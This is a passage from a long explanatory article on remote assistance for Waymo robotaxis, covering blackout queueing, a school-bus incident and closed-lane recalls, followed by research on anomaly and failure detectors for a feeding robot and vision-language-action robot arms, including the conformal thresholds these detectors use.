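Then the power fails. Each car now reaches a dark signal every five minutes of driving and asks for confirmation at one in three of these signals, or once per 15 minutes of driving. The 300 cars send 20 requests a minute at first, but the agents can answer only 10. Cars waiting for an answer don't reach new signals, so the rate of new requests falls as more cars stop.

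| Minutes after the power fails | Cars stopped | New requests per minute | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 15 | 95 | 14 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 130 | 11 | 13 minutes |
| 60 | 147 | 10 | 15 minutes |

The queue settles when new requests match the agents' capacity:

cars still driving / 15 = 10.

This leaves 150 cars driving and 150 stopped. The agents are working at full speed, and each request would have stopped a car for only a minute if no others were waiting.

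In the simple rule for asking, p > h / F, the penalty for asking a question (h) is fixed. In the blackout, h depends on how many other cars are asking. If the penalty is proportional to the wait, it rises 15-fold in this example, so a car that normally asks when its chance of failure is above 2% should now ask only above 30%. Neither threshold accounts for the delay each question causes for the cars behind it in the queue.

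Real traffic can make things worse than the table suggests. A car that has received its answer still can't move if another robotaxi is blocking it, so Smith argues that agents may need to free particular cars first. They can't do this well if the system treats every car as a separate case.

Waymo's main fix was to send the fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company says it added the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It also promised to improve its emergency planning and training for first responders.

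Having the cars ask less often is a reasonable way to prevent this kind of overload. If the cars in the example asked at one dark signal in ten, they would send six requests a minute and the queue would disappear. Doubling the number of agents would only just keep up with the original 20 requests a minute. But asking less often also removes a check on the software. Little is lost if agents nearly always agreed with it, but if they sometimes caught a mistake, some cars will now make it. Waymo hasn't said how often an agent's reply changed what a car did.

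The fix is also specific to power cuts. A flood or a large fire could leave many cars unsure about the same new situation at once, and information about the electricity supply wouldn't help. Even in a power cut, a car that confidently applies the four-way-stop rule can make a mistake if a police officer is directing traffic.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car did much of what a designer would want but still broke the law. The NTSB's preliminary report reconstructed the incident partly from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

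The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, five human drivers made the same mistake, and nobody crashed.

The car was right to stay where it was at first, and it asked about the fact that mattered, but the helper's wrong answer led it to drive on when that was unsafe. Pathak and Krishna's simulations had already shown that an unreliable helper makes asking less worthwhile, and in this case asking led to a worse result than staying put would have.

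Every company told Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice. His staff argue that this incident casts doubt on that claim, and their objection seems sound. Software can reject advice to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall. Rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the software asked for help because its own evidence was inconclusive. A safer design might require stronger evidence for moving than for staying put, such as a second agent's opinion or a clear view of the stop arms folding back.

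Markey's staff also ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Waymo requires only a local licence for its overseas agents, but this agent was in Michigan, so the company's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the error. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain it either. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

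The software had a related problem, and in December 2025 Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update it. A recall of automated cars can consist entirely of a software update, so the cars may stay on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before its signals had ended. The January incident came after this recall, and the NTSB later began looking into another in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

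In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It isn't clear how many involved a request for help. Better software would help if cars misread the bus by themselves, but it might do little to prevent violations caused by agents' wrong answers.

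### Closed freeway lanes

A car can ask for help only if its software detects that something may be wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, describes several cases where this detection seems to have failed. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars didn't recognise signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

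According to the filing, the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the second case, a car may have detected the cones and driven through them anyway. The filing doesn't specify which cause applied to which car.

The filing also doesn't record whether any car asked for help before or after entering a closed lane. The Phoenix cars probably didn't ask beforehand, because a car that hasn't recognised a closure has no reason to ask about it.

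Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance once a car was inside a construction zone. The last change suggests that remote agents could previously do less for such a car, but the filing gives no details.

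The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November after another software update. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November recall notice, which attributes the problem to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

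On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. It called the driverless service there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280.

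The patrol was carrying out a traffic break, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break but staying behind the police car, a sensible response that didn't require him to know what the manoeuvre was for.

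Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November. The recalls appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for closed freeway lanes, and the other is for intersections where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo finished the intersection update on 6 November but was still working on the freeway fix on 30 November. To get the freeway ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

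Neither the DMV's published statements nor Waymo's replies to the press mention a request for help in the November incidents, so it is unclear from them whether the cars failed to detect a problem, detected one and drove on, or asked for help and got bad advice. Each failure would need a different fix. For example, adding remote agents would not help if the cars never contacted them.

Waymo points out that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Those figures matter for judging the service as a whole, but a car can fail to recognise that it shouldn't be in a construction zone and still avoid hitting anything.

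### How often do the cars ask?

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff intervene. The companies present remote assistance as a minor part of their service. They told his office that their software can perform every driving task safely without it, and Waymo says its cars only "occasionally" ask for confirmation at dark traffic signals.

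Waymo's staffing figures put a rough upper limit on how much help its cars can get from remote agents. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 rides in that time. That is less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, so people can't be guiding the cars for most of each journey. But if a typical answer takes 30 seconds, the agents could still handle about three requests per ride, so we can't tell from these figures whether requests are rare.

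The rate of help requests alone could mislead in the same way as a disengagement rate, because cars that ask whenever they are slightly unsure would look worse than cars that keep driving without asking. If none of the cars in the freeway incidents asked for help, those incidents added nothing to Waymo's count of requests.

This is a reason to publish more than the rate. Outsiders would need to know how often agents answer wrongly, how often the software rejects their advice, and how many requests the car resolves before anyone replies. They would also need the number of requests at busy times and the length of the waits to judge whether there are enough agents for another blackout. Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty for its present fleet to keep its February ratio of agents to cars, but even that might be too few if many cars request help at once.

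California's updated rules for automated vehicles add standards for remote staff and require broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. They also let local emergency officials temporarily close an area to automated vehicles, which can keep the cars out of a dangerous place even when their software doesn't recognise the danger.

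## A feeding robot that detects when something is going wrong

Some of Waymo's cars may have driven into closed lanes because their software never recognised the closure. This kind of mistake is even less acceptable in a feeding robot, because something can go wrong while its spoon is in a person's mouth. Charles Kemp's laboratory at Georgia Tech spent several years developing monitors for such a robot.

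*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes the robot, a PR2, which is a large wheeled machine with two arms. When the user clicks a button, the robot scoops up some yogurt. After another click, a camera on the robot's wrist locates the user's mouth, and the robot places the tip of the spoon 4 cm inside. One spoonful takes about 40 seconds. Commercial feeding robots generally stop outside the mouth, so the user has to lean forward to eat, which some people can't do. The PR2's arms yield when pushed, which limits the force of a collision, but the robot still has to detect the collision and stop.

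### Why one sensor isn't enough

The laboratory listed 12 common anomalies, its term for departures from a normal run. Some come from the user, who might knock the spoon, push the robot's arm, eat too forcefully or call out. Others come from events nearby, such as a loud noise, or from the robot, which might miss the mouth, hit the face or freeze.

These faults affect different sensors. A force sensor in the spoon's handle measures a knock to the spoon, but a push higher up the arm is more likely to show up in the joint torques. The microphone picks up a shout. If the user turns away and the spoon stops in empty air, there may be no unusual force or sound. The robot can detect this by comparing the spoon's position, calculated from the joint angles, with the mouth's position in the camera image.

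A robot can detect some faults only by combining signals. *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation* (Park, Erickson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of pushing a microwave door shut. The force rises until the latch clicks, then drops. A strong push and silence are each normal on their own, but a strong push that never produces a click suggests that something is blocking the door.

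### A threshold that changes during the movement

The 2016 detector uses a hidden Markov model, which represents a movement as a sequence of stages. The stages are "hidden" because the robot has to infer them from its sensor readings. Each stage has typical sensor readings and a probability of leading to each later stage. After training on normal runs, the model calculates a log-likelihood, a number that is higher the more closely the readings so far fit a normal run.

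A fixed alarm threshold works poorly because the log-likelihood changes a lot as readings accumulate, even when nothing is wrong. The detector therefore raises an alarm when

log-likelihood < μ − c × σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood in normal runs at the same point in the movement. A larger c means fewer false alarms and more missed faults. Suppose c is 2. If normal runs average 100 early in the movement, with a standard deviation of 15, the threshold is 70. If they later average 160, with a standard deviation of 30, the threshold is 100. A value of 90 is then acceptable early on but sets off an alarm later.

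The detector measures progress by the probability that the movement is in each stage. If it used elapsed time instead, it could compare a slow but normal run with the wrong part of the movement.

Park and colleagues tested the detector on six able-bodied volunteers, with 20 normal feeding runs and 12 anomalous ones for each. To create the anomalies, they shifted the robot's estimate of the mouth's position by 3 to 8 cm, or asked the volunteer to push the spoon or arm, yell "stop" or move out of the way. Combining force, sound, and the distance and angle between spoon and mouth worked better than using any one of these signals. Force alone had worked fairly well for pushing doors and switches, but it did poorly in feeding, perhaps because the force fluctuates while the spoon is in someone's mouth. At the same false alarm rate, the changing threshold caught more anomalies than a fixed one.

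The researchers trained and tested each model on the same person, so these results don't show how well it would work for a new user.

*Multimodal anomaly detection for assistive robots* (Park, Kim and Kemp, 2019) compared eight detectors on feeding and other tasks. A new version that used a different regression method to set the threshold had the highest AUROC overall, but an improved version of the original detector raised the alarm sooner on artificial anomalies. Larger anomalies also tended to set off alarms sooner, so a gentle collision may last longer before the robot reacts.

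### Reconstructing 17 signals

The hidden Markov model used a few hand-picked features. In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-Based Variational Autoencoder* (2018), Park, Hoshi and Kemp replaced it with a neural network that takes 17 signals: sound energy, three components of force, seven joint torques, and the three-dimensional positions of the spoon and mouth. The robot checks them 20 times a second.

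Like the SelfOracle monitor for driving, the network compresses and reconstructs its input, and the researchers train it only on normal runs. It is recurrent, meaning that each reconstruction also depends on earlier readings. It is also variational, which here means it produces a mean and a spread for each signal instead of a single value. During training, the researchers add noise to the input so that the network can't simply learn to copy it. They also encourage the compressed version to change steadily from the start of the movement to the end, so that it reflects the robot's progress.

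The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the actual readings under the reconstructed distribution. For a single signal with reading x, reconstructed mean m and standard deviation s, it is

score = ½ log(2πs²) + (x − m)² / (2s²).

A second model learns the usual score for each state of the movement, and the alarm threshold is that score plus a constant. The table shows this for the force on the spoon, with invented numbers and a constant of 3.

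| Moment | Reconstructed force | Measured force | Score | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the mouth | 0.5 ± 0.5 N | 0.6 N | 0.2 | 3.7 | No |
| Approaching the mouth | 0.5 ± 0.5 N | 3 N | 12.7 | 3.7 | Yes |
| In the mouth | 3 ± 1 N | 3 N | 0.9 | 4.4 | No |
| In the mouth | 3 ± 1 N | 7 N | 8.9 | 4.4 | Yes |

A force of 3 N is normal when the user's lips close on the spoon, but it sets off the alarm if the spoon hasn't reached the mouth yet.

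The main test used 352 runs from eight able-bodied volunteers, 160 of them anomalous. The researchers tested each volunteer's runs with a detector fine-tuned on the other seven. The paper's total of 1,555 runs includes another 1,203 normal ones, which served only for initial training. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Four chosen features | 17 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 0.812 | Training failed |
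| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.811 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| Recurrent variational autoencoder | 0.856 | 0.871 |

Most of the improvement over the hidden Markov model came from the new network, which scored 0.044 higher with the same four features. Using all 17 signals added only about 0.015, and the extra training runs may account for part of that. The paper's introduction gives the gain from the added signals as 0.064, but that figure matches the new network's lead over the recurrent autoencoder. The added signals didn't help the ordinary autoencoder.

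Park and colleagues don't report detection delays in seconds. In one example, where a volunteer deliberately collided with the spoon, the first alarm came as the accumulated force began to rise. They plot false alarm rates as a curve over many settings but don't recommend a setting. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a user would be interrupted unnecessarily once every 20 spoonfuls on average.

### Learning only from normal runs

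Both detectors learn only from runs in which nothing went wrong, so training them doesn't require hitting people in the face with a spoon hundreds of times, which would be hard to justify. They may also catch faults that nobody thought to list. The researchers still needed anomalies for testing, but they could stage a limited number and let the volunteers control the timing and force of their own actions.

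The disadvantage is that the detectors measure how unusual a run is, not how dangerous it is. A user who laughs or tries a chewy new food might set off an alarm. The volunteers who provided the data were aged 19 to 35 and were told not to move their upper bodies, so a user with a tremor might look anomalous at every spoonful. Training on more people and foods should reduce these false alarms, and the 1,203 extra runs included six foods and five utensils. But as the range of normal readings widens, more real faults may fall within it.

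Some dangers may not affect the signals. A user could start to choke quietly after the spoon has left their mouth, when the force and position readings are normal. Park and colleagues suggest that future robots may need an emergency alarm to call a caregiver for users who can't deal with such problems themselves.

### From an alarm to a response

When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot stops and moves its arm back to where the current step began, keeping the spoon level so the food doesn't spill. The user can trigger the same response with a stop button that fills the screen while the robot moves.

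The robot needs to know what went wrong to choose a good response. Retreating makes sense after a collision, but if the robot has misjudged where the mouth is, it may miss again on the next attempt. If a slammed door set off the alarm, the robot could have carried on.

In *A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2017) added a neural network that classifies the type and cause of each detected anomaly. A collision with the spoon, for example, can result from the user's movement or from a fault in the robot. The robot might wait if the user moved, but locate the mouth again or alert a caregiver if the fault was its own. The researchers propose using the classifier to correct movements and plan recoveries, but the feeding system's standard response was still to stop and retreat.

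The researchers tested the monitor in the laboratory with eight able-bodied volunteers, and then in the California home of Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and can't speak.

| Accuracy | Laboratory | Evans's home |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | 83% | 86% |
| Classifying the type | 90% | 90% |
| Classifying the cause | 81% | 54% |

Detecting faults and classifying their types worked about as well in the home, but the monitor identified the right cause only about half the time, so a robot that chose its response by cause would often have chosen wrongly. The home test used a different PR2, the lighting varied from morning to night, and Evans controlled the robot with a head tracker. With only one participant, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered. The classifier also needs examples of each kind of fault, so it loses the main advantage of learning only from normal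 runs.

The project poster *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Park and Kemp, 2017) reports 86.36% detection accuracy over 110 runs in the home, or 95 correct judgments and 15 mistakes. It doesn't separate the mistakes into false alarms and missed anomalies. Evans strongly agreed that he felt safe using the system and agreed, less strongly, that anomaly detection made him feel safer.

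The laboratory later tested the feeding system with eight other people whose motor impairments made it hard to eat unaided. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure happened when a participant accidentally clicked the stop button. But the researchers had made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms, and an experimenter stood ready to stop the robot. The study is therefore good evidence that the robot can feed people, but not much evidence about how well the monitor detects problems.

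Their concern about false alarms was reasonable. When Park tested the robot on himself over several months, 16 of 444 runs failed (3.6%), some because of false alarms. Anomalies were also far more common in the 2018 test data, at 45% of runs, than they would be in everyday use, so a larger share of everyday alarms would be false.

### Newer ways to combine sensors

*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes a detector for tasks in which contact forces are important. It needs at most three demonstrations, far fewer than the feeding robot's training runs. The detector estimates two kinds of uncertainty. Natural variation between normal runs sets its sensitivity at each moment, much like the feeding robot's changing threshold. Uncertainty from a lack of examples determines how much confidence to place in a detection. This could help when something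 is unfamiliar but harmless, because a robot could respond to a low-confidence alarm by slowing down or asking the user before abandoning the spoonful.

The feeding detectors reduced the camera image to the position of the mouth, so they had no visual information about a cup tipping over beside the bowl. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs features that describe the content of the video. It adds a scene graph, which is a structured description of the objects in view and their relationships, and readings from the robot's internal sensors. Video features alone detected anomalies effectively, and the additional data improved the results. Combining sensors also helped in the feeding experiments, although accuracy can't be compared directly because the tasks and data were different.

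*MAIA*, published in October 2026, aims to anticipate anomalies during physical contact. It uses camera images, force readings and the robot's planned movements to model how the contact should develop. For a feeding robot, the planned movements could be the most useful addition, because they might show that the spoon is about to press too hard before the force sensor registers it. Many recent detectors for learned robot policies also try to predict the results of planned actions, but according to *MAIA*, they seldom model the physical interaction explicitly.

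## Failure detectors for general-purpose robot arms

The feeding robot repeated one movement, so a few hundred runs were enough to define what was normal. A general-purpose arm may have to fold towels, stack plates, and sometimes follow an instruction it has never received before, so its monitor has to distinguish runs that are failing from runs that are only unfamiliar.

### Why a failing arm may show no sign of trouble

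Many of these arms use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two models that appear often in this research, produce movements as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words. Another, π0, starts with random noise and reshapes it step by step into a movement, a technique called flow matching. Smaller models that learn a single task often use diffusion, which works similarly. Most of these models output a sequence of several future movements at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then takes new images and computes another chunk.

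A conventional motion planner can return an error when it finds no path to a cup. A learned policy has no equivalent error because it outputs a movement for any image it receives, and the motors carry it out. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows a simulated run in which the learned policy OpenVLA missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement, with no error to report because nothing in the robot had broken.

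The policy's own probabilities aren't good predictors of failure either. When Gu and colleagues used the probabilities of π0-FAST's movement tokens to predict failures on new tasks with a real arm, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. One likely reason is that these models learn to match what a person did next in the recordings, and a movement can be typical of the recordings but wrong for the scene in front of the camera.

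*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two groups. In erratic failures, the robot switches between incompatible plans, for example by starting to pass an obstacle on the left and then on the right. In task progression failures, the robot moves consistently but doesn't complete the task. It may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. A monitor that looks for jerky or inconsistent movement will miss the second group.

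### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these monitors use conformal prediction to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 successful rollouts and wants to flag at most 10% of future successful ones. She notes the highest score in each rollout, sorts the 99 numbers and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold.

This works because of a simple argument about ranks. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old scores and itself. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 10 places, and the chance of that is 10%. With N successful rollouts and a target of α, the threshold is the score at rank

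(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With fewer than nine rollouts and a 10% target, this rank is higher than the number of scores, so no threshold can give the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs. It puts no limit on missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. A monitor that gave every run a random score would satisfy the same 10% bound and miss 90% of failures. A paper that reports a conformal guarantee therefore still has to show by experiment that its monitor catches failures.

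The 10% false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 rollouts the engineer might have recorded. With any one set, the true rate could easily be 7% or 13%.

As with the feeding robot, a single threshold works poorly because normal scores change during the task. Setting a separate threshold for each moment, each with a 10% false alarm rate, would cause far too many false alarms over a whole run. With 50 independent checks per run, 99.5% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm. Real checks are not independent, so the actual figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 10%.

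Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a method that avoids this problem. They split the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies the average score μ and a measure of spread s for each moment of the task. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest deviation from μ at any moment, measured in units of s. They then apply the ranking rule to these largest deviations to get a single number h, and the monitor raises an alarm when

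score > μ + h × s.

Both μ and s change over time, so the threshold does too. Each rollout contributes only its worst moment, so the bound applies to the whole run.

### FAIL-Detect: learning from successes only

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure. Its best score, logpZO, combines features from the camera images with the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper. The researchers train a flow-matching network to turn observations from the human demonstrations used to train the policy into random noise with a known distribution. When the robot runs, the network converts each new observation in one step, and the score is the squared length of the result. Observations unlike those in the demonstrations tend to score higher.

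The researchers compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They also tested a real two-armed Franka robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the simulated camera by 10 cm during the run, crumpled the real towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one.

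Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures seem to use whichever score did best in each setting, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower with a score chosen in advance. The real-robot tests also included few failures. In the ordinary towel-folding test, only two of 50 runs failed, so catching or missing one changes the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

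On the real robot, thresholds based on ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, once conditions changed. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

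### Combining two warning signs

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, has a separate part for each of their two groups of failures. The part for erratic failures, STAC, compares successive action chunks where they overlap. If a policy plans 16 movements and the robot carries out eight before the policy plans again, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A large difference between the two sets suggests the policy is switching between plans. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, so STAC samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a conformal threshold.

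The other part uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues argue that this delay is acceptable because a robot that isn't making progress seldom needs urgent help. That is reasonable for a stalled arm, but less so for one that is smoothly doing something dangerous, such as putting a hot pan on a plastic tray.

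In simulated and real tasks with diffusion policies, Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures, and 18% more than either part alone. The conformal bound on false alarms applies only to STAC. Either part can stop the robot, so the complete system can exceed that bound.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when two warning signs occur together. One is a series of unfamiliar observations. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers use successful runs to train one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network. The trained network copies less accurately when the observations are unfamiliar.

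The other sign is uncertainty about what to do next. A robot with three cups in front of it could correctly reach for any of them, so widely different plans don't necessarily mean that the policy is uncertain. FIPER therefore sorts sampled movements into bins and computes their entropy, which is about 1.1 (log 3) if the movements fall equally into three of 20 bins and about 3.0 (log 20) if they spread evenly over all 20.

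Because FIPER requires both signs, it doesn't raise an alarm when the robot handles an unfamiliar scene well. But it will miss the policy's confident mistakes in familiar scenes. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments. In a later comparison, discussed below, Liu and colleagues found more mixed results.

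### SAFE: looking for failure inside the policy

FAIL-Detect and FIPER treat departures from successful runs as warning signs, which is a weakness for a robot meant to handle new tasks. Gu and colleagues instead trained their monitor, SAFE, on both successes and failures from many tasks, hoping that the failures would have something in common.

SAFE detects failures from the numbers in the last layer of the vision-language-action model, just before the model converts them into a movement. In the simpler of its two versions, a small network turns these numbers into a value between 0 and 1 at each step, and the failure score is the running total of these values. Training pushes the total up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. People only have to label whether each run succeeded, not when a failure began. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

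The researchers tested SAFE on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and on another simulated benchmark called SimplerEnv. They also used a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In every test, they kept some tasks out of the training data. These are the AUROCs for the simpler version:

| Policy and tests | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
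|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 |

In simulation, SAFE generalised fairly well to new tasks. On the real arm, its AUROC fell to 0.642, though no other method did better. A version of FAIL-Detect's logpZO score reached only 0.522, even though Gu and colleagues had adapted it to learn from failures as well. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, π0-FAST often failed in the same way, with unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view, and a monitor can learn to recognise this on any task.

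The conformal bound also became less reliable. When the researchers applied thresholds set on familiar tasks to new ones, false alarms exceeded the target in three of five tests. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data.

The LIBERO simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last the longest, and a simple timer could identify every failure. SAFE's running total tends to grow with time, so this could have inflated its AUROC. To prevent that, Gu and colleagues cut all the runs of each task to the length of the shortest one before calculating the AUROC.

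SAFE's results on early warning are harder to interpret. SAFE often raised an alarm before a person watching the recording would have taken over. But when a robot kept missing a grasp, the annotators waited for several attempts before marking a failure, so a monitor could be "early" just by reacting to the first miss. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so SAFE had probably learned which tasks or starting positions tended to end badly. That could help someone decide whether to start a run, but it's different from noticing a mistake as it develops.

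### Which part of a failed run contains the warning?

If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the whole run as a failure, including the good grasp. Work from 2026 tries to give the monitor a more accurate training signal.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) still label only whole runs, but they don't assume that every moment of a failed run looks bad. They train the monitor to make its highest score in a failed run exceed its highest score in a successful run by a set margin. They also train it to make the average score after the sharpest jump in a failed run exceed the average before it. The monitor thus learns to place the jump where the evidence changes most, and the jump was close to the failure times people had marked. In tests with three policies, including tests on a real xArm 6, balanced accuracy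 was up to 11.7% higher than with the best earlier classifier.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini, a commercial AI model, watch videos of the runs and mark when each failure became apparent, which cost about one cent per failed run. From each failed run, they used only the part before that moment to train their monitor, VLA-TuG. They reason that later images would teach the monitor to recognize, for example, a carrot the robot has already dropped, when it needs to recognize one the robot is about to drop.

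The score for early detection is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught by the marked time against the false alarm rate, up to a rate of 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that guessed at random would score about 20. On simulated tasks that required an entirely new skill, VLA-TuG scored 39.0, compared with 30.1 for the better version of SAFE. On new tasks with a real robot, the scores were 25.8 and 25.1, both only a little better than guessing.

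VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure from ten categories, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. A robot could use this to decide whether to retry the grasp or call a person. On new tasks in simulation, its top prediction was up to 79% more accurate than always choosing the most common category, but on the real robot the improvement was only 8%.

Podolinsky and colleagues' calibration method addresses the main gap in the conformal guarantee. It uses failed runs as well as successful ones to look for a threshold that limits false alarms and also catches a required share of failures in time. If none qualifies, the method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the false alarm target. The thresholds it did return met both requirements every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of the cases with a threshold,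 whereas the conformal methods met it in at most 21% of the experiments.

A limit on missed failures also lets an engineer calculate how far to trust an alarm. If π is the share of runs that fail, β the minimum share of failures caught and α the maximum false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is correct is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

If a detector catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of successful runs, 80% of its alarms are correct for a robot that fails half the time, but only about 8% are correct for one that fails in 2% of runs.

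### Predicting what a movement will do

ReAP, the two-part monitor that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, also avoids treating the early part of a failed run as a failure. Its target score during training stays at 0 for successful runs and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over failed ones.

To check that ReAP's predictor uses the proposed movement when estimating its result, the researchers replaced that movement with one from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. Even a simple detector built on general-purpose image features slightly outperformed SAFE on OpenVLA in their combined measure of accuracy and earliness. As in the audit of driving networks, a monitor did well without the policy's internal activations.

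Liu and colleagues tested ReAP and earlier monitors on the same runs, so accuracy can be compared with earliness. They report balanced accuracy, the average time of the first alarm, and a score that combines the two. The shares of failures caught and false alarms in this table are calculated from those three numbers. The time of the first alarm is given as a percentage of the failed run's length, and a missed failure counts as 100%. All results are for LIBERO-10 and are averaged over false alarm targets from 5% to 25%.

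| Monitor | OpenVLA: failures caught | OpenVLA: false alarms | OpenVLA: first alarm | π0: failures caught | π0: false alarms | π0: first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 33% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 49% | 12% | 64% | 84% | 11% | 38% |
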